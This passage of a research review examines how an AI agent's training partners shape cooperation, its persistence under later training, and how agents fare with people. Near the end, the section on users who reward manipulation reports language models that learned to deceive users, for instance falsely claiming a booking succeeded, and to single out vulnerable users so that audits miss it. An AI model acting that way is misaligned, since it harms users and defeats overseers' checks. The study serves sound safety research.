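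These comparisons mainly concern the kind of partner, since each method produced different ones. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing order by training a new agent with all the partners from a finished ROTATE run, available from the start. The original learner, which had met the partners as they appeared, did better in three of the six tasks and about equally well in the other three. Researchers on continual learning often treat training on everything at once as an upper bound for sequential learning, so this result is evidence for sequential exposure.

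But the two learners also divided their training time among the partners differently. The new agent spent the same time with each partner, while ROTATE draws evenly from the partners that exist so far, so early partners take part in many more rounds of training than late ones. In the apple game, the final set contained 30 partners. If ROTATE added one per round and all rounds were equally long, its learner would have trained with the first partner for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30, or about four rounds in total, and with the last for a thirtieth of a round, which is about 120 times less. This imbalance, rather than the order, could explain the difference in scores. The experiment also had only three runs per task.

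Dropping early partners from training can also hurt performance. When Wang and colleagues trained the learner only with the newest partner in each round, it did worse with held-out partners in every task except the kitchen where players can work alone. They had expected this, because such a learner can forget how to work with earlier partners.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adapts the kitchen as well as the partner. The partners are frozen earlier versions of the learner, and the kitchens come from a set of 6,000. For each partner, the algorithm stores the kitchens in which the pair scored lowest and returns to these more often than to the others. As the learner improved, the share of very difficult kitchens among those stored rose, so training moved from easier to harder kitchens without anyone planning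 the order.

You et al. tested the learner in five new kitchens with a program that imitates human play. In all five, it did better than agents trained by three other methods, one of which chose kitchens at random. With 20 human players, it did better in every kitchen except the most difficult one. You et al. also found that choosing kitchens by low score worked better than choosing them by regret. This seems to conflict with the success of ROTATE, but the two studies measured regret differently. ROTATE trains a best response to each partner, while the methods You et al. tested estimated regret roughly from the learner's own prediction errors. You et al. acknowledge that choosing by low score may select pairings too difficult to learn from.

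Their comparison doesn't isolate order either, because the agents' partners and mix of kitchens also differed. The method that chose kitchens at random trained the learner with a current copy of itself instead of earlier versions, and it didn't concentrate on difficult kitchens.

Researchers could use either method to set up a proper test of order. They could record every pairing the algorithm chose during one run, then train new learners on the same pairings in the original order, in reverse and at random, so that all the learners would meet the same co-players in the same places equally often. To rule out an effect of the last phase, they could end every learner's training with the same mixed set of pairings before testing it with held-out co-players. In a social dilemma, the same procedure could show whether order affects how an agent treats a co-player it could exploit.

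## Whether early social learning survives later training

Commercial agents are trained extensively on coding, search and similar tasks, and most of this training offers no reward for treating others well. The fourth of the five claims is that a tendency to cooperate survives such training. To test it, researchers can train an agent among other agents, then reward it for something that conflicts with what it learned, and record how quickly its behaviour changes. They also need to know whether the later training includes replay, which is continued training on stored earlier experience alongside the new, because an agent trained with replay is still learning the early lesson.

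Brennan and colleagues give the most detailed account of this problem, although their agents follow or break a rule and have no co-players.

### A learner that counts

In their model, an agent chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, when a user asks an assistant for a confidential document, the assistant can complete the task by sending it or follow the rule by withholding it. In some situations, humans sometimes reward completing the task and sometimes reward following the rule. In the rest, they never reward completing the task, and completing it counts as a violation.

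The agent exists in many copies, and only the copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and conduct 20% of the time, with the same result for every copy. If all copies take the task action, the whole group dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. If a share f of them takes it, the logarithm of the group's size grows each round by an average of

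0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f)

plus a constant. This is highest at f = 0.8, so selection favours a group that takes each action as often as the environment rewards it. The result requires the copies to share the same fate. If a different person judged each copy independently, a group that always took the task action would grow fastest.

An agent does not know these frequencies in advance, so the learner estimates them by counting. It keeps separate counts for each situation and starts as if it had already seen one reward for the task and one for conduct. Its probability of taking the task action is the task's share of the rewards it has counted. Suppose it meets a situation n times among simulated humans who always reward conduct, and then m times in a setting that rewards only the task. It now violates the rule with probability

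(1 + m)/(2 + n + m)

After 139 conduct exposures, this fraction is 1/141, or less than 1%. After another 21 task-only exposures, it is 22/162, or about 14%. It reaches one half when the number of task-only exposures, m, equals the number of conduct exposures, n, so reversing the tendency takes as many exposures as acquiring it did.

The formula depends only on the totals, so the order of the two phases makes no difference. It is therefore not enough to support Ngo's argument about timing, which depends on early lessons being harder to dislodge than late ones.

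### The first violation comes much sooner

An agent can break a rule long before it does so most of the time. Just before the jth task-only exposure, the counting learner violates with probability j/(n + 1 + j), which is about j/n while j is small compared with n. The chance of getting through m exposures without a violation is therefore roughly

exp(−(1 + 2 + … + m)/n) ≈ exp(−m²/2n)

This falls to one half when m is about √(2n ln 2), or 1.18√n. With a hundred times as many conduct exposures, the reversal takes a hundred times as long, but the first violation takes only about ten times as long.

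The table compares the counting learner with a forgetful one, which moves its estimate 10% of the way towards each new observation. "Reversal" is the number of task-only exposures before the learner violates at least half the time. "First violation" is the number after which at least one violation is more likely than not.

| Conduct exposures | Counting: reversal | Counting: first violation | Forgetful: reversal | Forgetful: first violation |
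|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 | 7 | 5 |

Beyond a certain point, more early training does not help the forgetful learner. Even the counting learner's figures look less reassuring when many copies of a model run at once. With 100 copies acting independently, the first violation comes about ten times sooner, after 4 exposures instead of 37 when n is 1,000.

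The square-root law applies because the learner acts in proportion to its estimate. Brennan and colleagues also consider milder selection, in which a copy that refuses a rewarded task still leaves some descendants. The best policy can then be to follow the rule every time until the estimated frequency of task rewards passes a threshold, which delays the first violation in proportion to n.

A developer can also give the learner a stronger starting assumption. If it begins as if it had seen 10,000 rewards for conduct and one for the task, then after 100 real conduct exposures it takes about 10,100 task-only exposures to reverse, though the first violation becomes likely after 119. But the assumption may be wrong. If humans reward the task 5% of the time and an operator keeps a group at 100 copies, the group's probability of surviving 139 exposures is 0.92 with the weak starting assumption and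 0.001 with the strong one. Under the strong assumption, usually no copy takes the task action on the occasions when humans reward it.

### Networks with and without replay

Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks on 144 situations to see whether they behave like the counting learner. The situations differed in how much was at stake for the task and for the rule, and in 60 of them the simulated humans never rewarded the task. The human phase lasted 20,000 rounds (about 139 per situation) and was followed by a task-only phase of 3,000 rounds (about 21 per situation).

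Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and took the task action with the predicted probability. Others learned to maximize their own reward. Each type had one version that trained on its whole history and one that trained only on the newest observation, with the same number of updates. The table gives the probability of a violation, averaged over five seeds. The last column gives this probability before the task-only phase, in an unfamiliar situation with twice as much at stake for the task as in any the networks had met.

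| Learner | After the task-only phase | At unfamiliar stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Counting learner | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Predicts rewards, full replay | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Predicts rewards, no replay | above 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Maximizes own reward, full replay | below 0.001 | 0.69 |
| Maximizes own reward, no replay | 1.0 | 0.83 |

The predicting network with replay closely matched the counting learner. The network without replay violated with a probability above 0.97 after only 3.5 task-only exposures per situation. Lengthening the early phase tenfold, to about 1,389 exposures, raised the number of exposures needed for a reversal from 129 to 1,197 with replay but left it at 1 without replay.

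These results support persistence less than they first appear to. At the end of the task-only phase, 20,000 of the 23,000 records in the full history (87%) still came from the human phase, so the network with replay was training mostly on the humans' rewards. Its violation probability of 0.12 is close to the 13% of records that came from the task-only phase. The early lessons survived because replay kept training the network on them. When Brennan and colleagues limited replay to the latest 2,000 records, the network responded to the new setting about 19 times as fast as with the full history, by their measure of response time.

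The reverse order began with 2,000 task-only rounds, followed by 20,000 rounds among humans. By the end, the counting learner and the predicting network with replay still committed violations about 10% of the time. Without replay, the predicting network's violation probability fell below 10% within about 30 rounds. Replay thus preserves bad lessons as well as good ones. Ngo's staged plan requires the habits learned in competition to fade, so it would work better without replay.

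The networks that maximized their own reward behaved differently because the best choice for one copy is whichever action the environment rewards more often. In the 60 situations where humans never rewarded the task, these networks learned to follow the rule every time. With full replay, they kept doing so throughout the task-only phase, since most of the stored records still favoured conduct. They should switch once task-only records outnumber the others, but the phase ended long before that. Without replay, the network always took the task action after 10 exposures per situation.

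These networks are in one respect the closer comparison to language models, which are also commonly trained to maximize reward. With replay, the network kept to the rule under contrary training. But it broke the rule 69% of the time when the task was worth more than any it had met before, and a developer who tested only familiar situations would have missed this.

### From rules to co-players

In this model, the rewarded action does not depend on what the agent does, and the agent learns which action was rewarded even when it chose the other one. Neither is usually true in a game with a co-player. An agent that always cooperates doesn't see what defecting would have earned, which could make an early habit last longer. But one defection may provoke retaliation, after which defecting again may earn more than cooperating, so the habit could also collapse faster than the counting formula predicts.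 The model is about following rules under selection, and its numbers do not carry over to cooperation.

Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on a language model, testing both orders of training with and without replay. They would also test a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, which might preserve early behaviour without replaying the early data.

### Storing the reward instead of the experience

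Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, tested another way to make early lessons last, this time in an agent that learned to help. The learner shared a small grid with a second player, who was trying to reach a green square but was blocked by a boulder. During the first 2,400 episodes, a caregiver rewarded the learner whenever the other player reached the square, and the learner discovered that it could clear the path by picking up the boulder. The caregiver then left, and the reward stopped.

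An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped helping. In a simpler version of the experiment, the learner itself had to reach the square, and each step forward carried a small penalty. Once the caregiver had gone, the learner did best by staying where it was.

A second agent had an additional network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action. After the caregiver left, the agent trained on these predictions and kept helping in newly generated grids. In the simpler task, an agent trained with one obstacle could also use its predicted rewards to learn to cope with five, and it did about as well as an agent still receiving the caregiver's real rewards.

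As with replay, the early training kept influencing the agent throughout the later phase, but through a stored reward rather than stored experience. The later phase was also a mild test, because nothing rewarded the agent for refusing to help. If a new task had offered a reward for ignoring the other player that was larger than the predicted reward for helping, the agent would presumably have learned to ignore the other player.

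The stored reward can also be wrong. In the simpler task, when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the predicting network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's predicted reward rose after the caregiver left, but it reached fewer goals. It had learned to move in loops that the network wrongly scored highly. An agent that keeps learning from an inaccurate prediction of its early reward may therefore gradually lose what it first learned.

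### Retraining a selfish language model

Later rewards can easily change how language models behave in games. In the experiments by Piche and colleagues, models cooperated less than they had at the start after training on their own score. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested the opposite change, from selfishness to cooperation.

In one experiment, Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, was trained on a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt disguised the two actions as "action1" and "action2". For 500 episodes, the model's reward was its own payoff, and it learned to defect, even against tit-for-tat. Each answer earned the payoff of only one round, which makes this result less surprising.

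For the next 500 episodes, Tennant and colleagues replaced the payoff with one of two moral rewards. The first was a penalty of 3 for defecting against a co-player that had just cooperated. The second was the sum of both players' payoffs. With either reward, the model lost part of its selfish strategy. During training, it did not become as cooperative as models that had received only moral rewards for all 1,000 episodes, but the two groups played similarly when tested after training.

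Early selfishness was therefore fairly easy to reverse, at least in the model's observed play. Tennant and colleagues did not test whether the model would return to defecting faster than one that had never learned to defect, which would reveal lasting effects of the first phase that ordinary play might not show. They also did not test the order that matters most for staged exposure, with moral rewards first and selfish payoffs second. And because they changed the reward but kept the same co-player, the experiment measures the effect of a new reward rather than a new co-player.

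The models only partly generalised what they had learned. In four other two-player games with new names for the actions, the models trained on the penalty almost never defected against a cooperator. Those trained on summed payoffs cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where defection would have raised the total. They seem to have learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the joint payoff. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models' behaviour changed, so part of what they had learned was tied to the words.

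*Pedagogical Games* also reports that training with moral rewards in numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive settings with unrelated content. The improvement appeared after training on repeated public goods games but not after pairwise games of reciprocity, and only when the difficulty of the games suited the model's ability. If this holds more widely, the choice of game could determine whether a model learns anything general that could survive later training.

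### Cooperation across a language model's training stages

Language models are already trained in stages, and published versions from different stages show how cooperation changes during training. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions from each of seven model families. The first had learned only to predict text. The second had also learned from example answers, and the third had trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and were told in the prompt that there was a 99% chance of another round each time.

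The table shows average cooperation, in percent, when models could see up to 40 past rounds. In the shared resource game, players cooperate by taking less. In the donation game, a player gives up some of its own reward to benefit two others. In the volunteer game, one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone. The joint project succeeds only if enough players join.

| Game | Text prediction only | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
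|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Shared resource | 65 | 31 | 23 |
| Donation | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| Volunteer | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Joint project | 87 | 76 | 78 |

The models cooperated less after the later training stages in all five games except the Traveler's Dilemma, where they made higher, more cooperative claims.

In the donation game, the text-only models in the first column cooperated about 54% of the time, close to chance, whether the total benefit to others was 2.4 times the donor's payment or only 1.1 times. The column therefore does not establish that training destroyed a cooperative disposition. Part of the later fall may instead reflect models that had begun to respond to the payoffs. Chance does not explain everything, though, because the text-only models cooperated well above half the time in the volunteer and joint-project games.

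A longer history has a clearer effect. Liu and colleagues also ran the games with only the last two rounds visible. Across six games, including one about trust, extending the visible history from two rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point in models trained only on text, 8 points after training on example answers and 11 points after training on preferences or rewards. At each later stage, the decline was larger than in the text-only version for six of the seven model families.

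Liu and colleagues suggest that models withdraw after a defection, and that their copies see this withdrawal and respond in turn. If neither side readily resumes cooperation, a longer record could keep old defections visible. They followed one model family through seven training stages instead of three. A late stage of reinforcement learning on following instructions raised cooperation again, but the stronger response to long histories remained, and a developer who checked only the level of cooperation would have missed it.

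A test with a single decision can also miss these changes. In one-off public goods games, the models cooperated about 9 points more after training on preferences or rewards than after training on example answers alone, but this advantage disappeared in repeated play.

The study examined open-weight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The training stages differed in many ways besides what they rewarded, but none varied the co-players an agent met. The study is therefore evidence that later training can change social behaviour, but it provides little evidence about whether the effects of early exposure to other agents would have lasted.

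### Cooperation carried into a new game

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained cooperation would hold up in a different game under instructions to exploit. It used the Red-Black Game, a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. In each round, teammates argued in turn and then voted on whether the team would cooperate. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to imitate cooperative arguments produced by a stronger model, Kimi-K2.

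Hsing and colleagues then placed the trained model in Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. Half consume mainly sugar and half mainly spice, so they have to trade. Agents negotiate in pairs and can break their promises. The researchers compared a population made up entirely of trained models with one of untrained models, and gave both the same instructions to behave as exploiters. The trained agents completed a trade in 91.5% of their encounters, compared with 21.6% for the untrained agents. Old age accounted for 85% of deaths in the trained population and 13% in the untrained one.

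The cooperative habit survived a change of game and contrary instructions, which is good evidence of transfer. But it might not survive contrary training, which, unlike instructions, would change the model's weights. The trained agents also traded only with one another, so no agent tried to exploit them. Hsing and colleagues had removed examples of retaliation from the training data and kept those in which the agent cooperated whatever its opponent did, so they may have produced a nearly unconditional cooperator.

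The trained model also changed how its teammates voted. Adding one to a team with four untrained models raised the team's cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%. When Hsing and colleagues let it state its recommendation but not argue for it, cooperation was only 38%. Argument can also spread defection. In a population of Llama models, one member trained to argue for defecting reduced cooperation from 62% to 13%.

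The trained models' influence partly persisted after they were removed. In teams with three trained models, cooperation reached 100%, then fell to 82.5% after untrained models replaced them. In teams with one, it fell from 92.6% to 64.3%. The untrained models' weights had not changed, so any lasting effect had to come through the text they could still read. The pessimism that models carried over from early games also came through text, in their prompts. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that the results of earlier rounds remained visible after the replacement. They suggest starting a fresh game among agents that had once played with a trained model, to test whether any effect lasts without that record.

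## How agents trained this way treat humans

The last of the five claims is that a disposition learned among artificial co-players extends to people. Trials with people measure how well a person and an agent score together and whether the person wants that agent as a partner. These two outcomes often diverge. Most of the trials use common-interest games, in which an agent has no reason to exploit anyone, so they mainly test whether agents can work with people.

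### Self-play agents in a kitchen with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced the Overcooked test to show why an agent's success against people in games like Go is little evidence that it can work with them. In a two-player competitive game, a person's mistake can only help the agent, but in a common-interest game, an agent that heads for a reward of 8, expecting the person to do their part, may get only 1 if the person doesn't.

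Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of training partner. One agent trained by self-play and another by population-based training, in which several agents learn together. For the third, they trained a network to imitate people, using about 16 recorded games between human pairs in each kitchen, and then trained an agent with this imitator as its partner. That agent did best when it started in self-play and gradually switched to the imitator. This is a staged exposure, but the study does not isolate the effect of the order, because a gradual switch also changes how much time the agent spends with each partner.

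Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitator scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for highest in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than each of the other two types. Carroll and colleagues did not ask which agents people preferred.

In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. People learned to work around these failures, which may be why the gap between agents was smaller with real people than with simulated humans.

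The imitator behaved more erratically than a trained agent, so Carroll and colleagues also considered whether it helped only by leading its partner into more situations. They thought this unlikely but suggested testing it by training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens. Jha and colleagues later succeeded with plain self-play in varied kitchens, which suggests that unfamiliar situations did cause part of the failure in 2019.

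### A population in place of human data

It is hard to find enough human partners for reinforcement learning. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained each agent for a billion steps. A person playing at the speed of their human trial would need more than six years without a break to provide that much experience. They instead used fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with saved versions of self-play agents. In this case, they used 32 self-play agents at three levels of skill.

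This trial gives unusually clear evidence that an agent's training partners affect how it performs with humans, because the main agents all had the same network and learning algorithm and differed only in their training partners. The 114 participants each played 20 one-minute episodes with a random sequence of agents, earning 10 cents for every soup. After every two episodes, they said which of the two agents they preferred. The table compares fictitious co-play with each alternative using t-values, which are differences divided by their standard errors. Values above about 2 are statistically significant.

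| Training partners of the other agent | Soups delivered | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| 32 agents learning together | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| A network imitating people | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| 32 self-play agents, fully trained versions only | 14.4 | 3.0 |

Fictitious co-play did best in every comparison on both measures, but its lead was much clearer in soups delivered than in people's preferences, partly because there were fewer preference reports. The two measures also gave different results in one case. People delivered about as many soups with the agent trained with an imitator of people as with the agent from the group that learned together, but they significantly preferred the agent trained with the imitator.

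The last row shows the value of training with unskilled partners. Both agents trained with the same 32 self-play agents, but only one also trained with their early versions. In simulation, the agent that met the early versions delivered 10.6 soups per episode when paired with a network that imitated people, and the other delivered 4.7. People stood still for much of the game, which untrained agents also do but skilled agents rarely do. An agent that has met only skilled partners has therefore seldom had to work around someone in the way. One participant noticed the difference and wrote that some agents "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

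In their own trial with human players, Zhao and colleagues found that agents given maximum-entropy training had the highest average score across five kitchens and did about as well as pairs of people. They used new players to compare these agents with ones trained by fictitious co-play and trajectory diversity, but took the scores for self-play and population-based training from the 2019 trial. They did not report which agents the players preferred.

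In 2019, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained a population of agents together to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. In a tournament with 40 people, humans and agents played as both teammates and opponents. Teams with agents won more often, and participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. Carroll and colleagues cautioned that a team may do well in such a game because the agent is individually skilled, even if it coordinates poorly. People may also rate a teammate as collaborative because it helps them win.

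### Hanabi players and the partners they disliked

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Two people played each shuffled deck, one with each agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with Other-Play and 85% with self-play, but kept the points they had scored before that. Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

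The self-play agent averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, but this success did not prepare it to play with people. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on an online Hanabi site, and 15 for the best rule-based agent with human partners. Other-Play roughly matched the rule-based agent's score, although the trials used different players.

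In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared an Other-Play agent with a rule-based one without telling players which was which. They also asked players which agent they liked, which Hu and colleagues had not done. The scores did not differ significantly, but people generally disliked the learned agent. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found it unpredictable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well.

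A larger trial suggests that people do not dislike learned partners in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 people. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, then rated both for qualities such as trust, predictability and teamwork. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings. Other-Play again received low ratings, comparable to those of a rule-based agent.

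Any-Play, another agent with low ratings, trained in a way that resembles fictitious co-play, the general approach that produced the most popular partner in Overcooked. In Hanabi, people seem to have cared more about whether they could make sense of a partner's moves. An off-belief learner trains with copies of itself but learns not to read private meanings into their actions.

The researchers also measured each agent's behaviour in games without people and checked how well it predicted the human ratings. The correlations in the table exclude an agent that played at random, because including it would have inflated many of them.

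| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Score with the human player | 0.20 |
| Score with its own copy | 0.17 |
| Score with agents from other runs of its algorithm | 0.23 |
| Score with agents of other types | 0.05 |
| Variety of its actions | 0.30 |
| How strongly the players' successive actions are related | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.20 means that the team's score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. None of the measures predicted the ratings strongly, and scores with agents of other types, which should be a good test of flexibility, did not predict them significantly.

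Players also reacted badly to visible mistakes. They could press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent's information already showed that the card was unplayable. Siu and colleagues calculate that discarding a known playable card 1 percentage point more often goes with a 9-point fall on their 35-point rating scale. That 1-point difference is larger than any among the non-random agents, all of which made this mistake at most 0.5% of the time. Within that range, the same slope gives a fall of at most 4.5 points.

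Researchers are still working out how to measure what people think of such partners. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops new questionnaires for this. In its study, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, with a rule-based agent derived from human play, and with a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one.

### Recognising what a person is doing

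Agents can also adjust to a person during a game. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called TALENTS. It starts with recordings of many artificial agents playing a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, timed orders and food that can burn. A network learns to predict each agent's next actions, and an algorithm groups similar styles of play into types. The new agent then trains with simulated partners of each type.

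When playing with a person, the agent keeps a weight for each type. After each of the person's actions, the agent multiplies each weight by a number that is larger if that type predicted the action well, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The agent adapts its play to the type with the largest weight. TALENTS also redistributes a small fraction of the total weight evenly among the types after each action, so that no type's weight becomes negligible.

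Suppose there are two types, and the one that fits the person gives each observed action a probability of 0.6, while the other gives it 0.2. After 100 actions, the odds in favour of the first type are 3¹⁰⁰ to 1. If the person then switches to the second style, an agent without redistribution needs another 100 actions to return to even odds. If the agent redistributes 2% of the weight after each action, the second type takes the lead four actions after the switch. In simulation, a version without redistribution did much worse after Li and colleagues replaced its partner halfway through an episode.

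In the human trial, 119 people each played a four-minute round with TALENTS and with two other agents, in one of three kitchens. One of these agents, GAMMA, had also trained with generated partners, and the other had learned a single best response to a population. People scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either. They also rated it higher than the best-response agent for trust and for how smoothly the team worked, but not significantly higher than GAMMA.

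Adaptation also had a drawback in simulation. In a kitchen where each player has a fixed part of the job, the best-response agent earned 69.7 points with held-out partners, while TALENTS earned only 28.3. Li and colleagues suggest that TALENTS did worse because it had prepared for partners with many styles of play, including unhelpful ones, while this kitchen required sticking to one role. The 2026 trial by Sheng and Paleja also had mixed results.

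### Keeping self-play close to human play

When interests partly conflict, an agent that does not understand people may misjudge whom to trust and how to coordinate. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, but each usually needs support from some of the others to advance. In the version without messages, players can signal their intentions only through their moves.

In 2021, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy entirely by self-play. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version, where one player's loss is the other's gain. In the seven-player game, they found its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games. This is the same weakness as in Hanabi, except that in Diplomacy other players can also join forces against an agent they do not understand.

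The following year, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the group added a penalty for departing from human play. Let h(a) be the probability that a network imitating people gives to action a, and let Q(a) be the action's expected value to the agent. The policy that best balances value against the penalty chooses each action with probability

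π(a) ∝ h(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people in some position support a neighbour 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and attacking is worth 0.2 more. With λ = 1, the agent attacks 12% of the time. With λ = 0.1 it attacks 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.02 almost always. The agent still trains with copies of itself, but the penalty makes those copies behave more like people, so it changes the kind of co-player the agent meets.

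The resulting agent, Diplodocus, played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Two versions of it had higher average scores than every other participant who had played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo. These results measure how well the agent did in games with people, and doing well in Diplomacy can include betraying an ally at the right moment. They therefore support training with human-like co-players, but do not show that such training makes an agent cooperative.

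### Warmth and competence in Coins

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) paired people with agents in Coins, the game in which players can profit by taking each other's coins. They trained four agents by self-play, two that valued only their own reward and two that preferred an equal split. One agent of each type made a random move half the time, which made it less competent.

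Across the first two studies, 200 people played with all four agents, rated their warmth and competence, and said which they preferred. They saw the agents that preferred an equal split as much warmer, and liked them better. One participant described feeling "anger and hatred" towards a selfish agent. Some who took coins from generous agents said they felt guilty.

In the third study, 301 people each played one episode with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. McKee and colleagues had already raised every payoff by 2 so that nobody could lose points. An agent rated one point warmer on a five-point scale had about twice the odds of being chosen again. Ratings of warmth and competence together explained 24% of the variation in these choices, by one common measure, while the person's score explained 10%.

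People were no more likely to stay with a more competent agent. In the first two studies, they even preferred the less competent of two equally warm agents. This may partly be because a selfish agent that moves at random half the time takes fewer of the person's coins, but the preference remained after McKee and colleagues accounted for the person's score. They left the reason for later research.

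These agents had trained only with copies of themselves, yet people could easily tell which were selfish. The agents treated humans as they had treated their co-players in training, including in a game where the human had real money at stake. The reward caused this behavior, since McKee and colleagues trained all four agents with the same sort of co-player. The study also shows a commercial pressure to build agents that seem warm, which may not be the agents that treat people well.

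### Users who reward manipulation

Language models can learn directly from users' ratings, and some users may give high ratings to answers that harm them. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training models on ratings from simulated users, played by another language model. The conversations included therapy-style chats, help with bookings, and advice about risky behaviour.

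Models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned higher ratings. For example, a model could tell a user that a failed booking had succeeded. In a further experiment, where only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating the rest appropriately. A developer who examined a random sample of conversations would see mostly good behaviour.

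Even a small group of vulnerable users is enough to reward manipulation if the model can identify them. Suppose every user rates an honest answer 0.7, while a manipulative answer gets 1 from vulnerable users and 0.1 from everyone else. If the model has to treat all users alike, manipulation earns a higher average rating only when more than two thirds of users are vulnerable. A model that can tell them apart can manipulate only the vulnerable users, gaining 0.3 from each, and answer the others honestly. If 2% of users are vulnerable, its average rating rises from 0.700 to 0.706. The gain is tiny, but the ratings give the model no incentive to forgo it.

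This effect comes from the kind of users present in training. If none of them rewarded manipulation, training the same model with the same algorithm would not reinforce it. Similarly, a learner that can test its co-players in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets more reward by exploiting unconditional cooperators, even if they are rare. The two cases differ in that a user who rates answers is both the model's co-player and the source of its reward, so changing the users also changes the reward.

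Adding ordinary safety training, or using another model to filter out harmful answers, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation more subtle. The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat some people differently from others without being told to. We can't infer from it how often real users are manipulated, because the victims were simulated and the models were much weaker than those of 2026.

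### Whether simulated co-players can replace people

The best evidence for training without human partners is that fictitious co-play beat an agent trained with an imitator of people, but that imitator was weak. Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games in each kitchen and trained the imitator on half of the data, about ten minutes of play at the speed of the trial. Carroll and colleagues had used about three times as much. The comparison shows that a varied population can be more useful than a poor model of people, but not whether it is more useful than a good one.

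Strouse and colleagues also used the other half of the recordings to build a second imitator, and they tested their agents with it before the human trial. The results helped them choose which agents to include in the trial, so human data influenced the selection of the fictitious co-play agents, though not their training.

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) argue in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that simulated partners cannot be enough when the details of human error matter. They propose training a network to play well through self-play in many kitchens, then training it to imitate people from recordings. The scarce human data then only has to teach the network how people depart from good play. In simulation, agents trained with these imitators did better than self-play agents, while agents trained with ordinary imitators did worse. Yang and colleagues did not test any of the agents with real people.

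Some of what makes an agent understandable to people may come from the design of its network rather than from exposure to other agents. People naturally hold up three fingers to ask for three objects, matching the gesture to the number. In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that networks are more likely to use such connections when they process the features of actions and observations together. Their agents coordinated with people without training on any human data.

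How well simulated partners prepare an agent to work with people therefore depends on what the agent has to learn. A simulated population can include partners who are slow, clumsy or divide the work differently, and this was enough to make agents useful to people in Overcooked. It is less likely to include the particular signals that human Hanabi players use, because many other signals would work equally well. It also won't necessarily reflect what people consider fair, which matters when interests conflict.

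The trials with people also leave the main part of the fifth claim untested. In Overcooked, researchers varied the co-players, but the agents had nothing to gain by exploiting anyone. Agents could exploit people in Coins, where researchers varied the agents' rewards instead of their co-players. Researchers could test this part of the claim by training identical, self-interested agents in Coins, some with unconditional cooperators and others with a mixture of reciprocators and defectors. They could then freeze the agents, pair them with people, and record both players' scores and whether the person chooses to stay.
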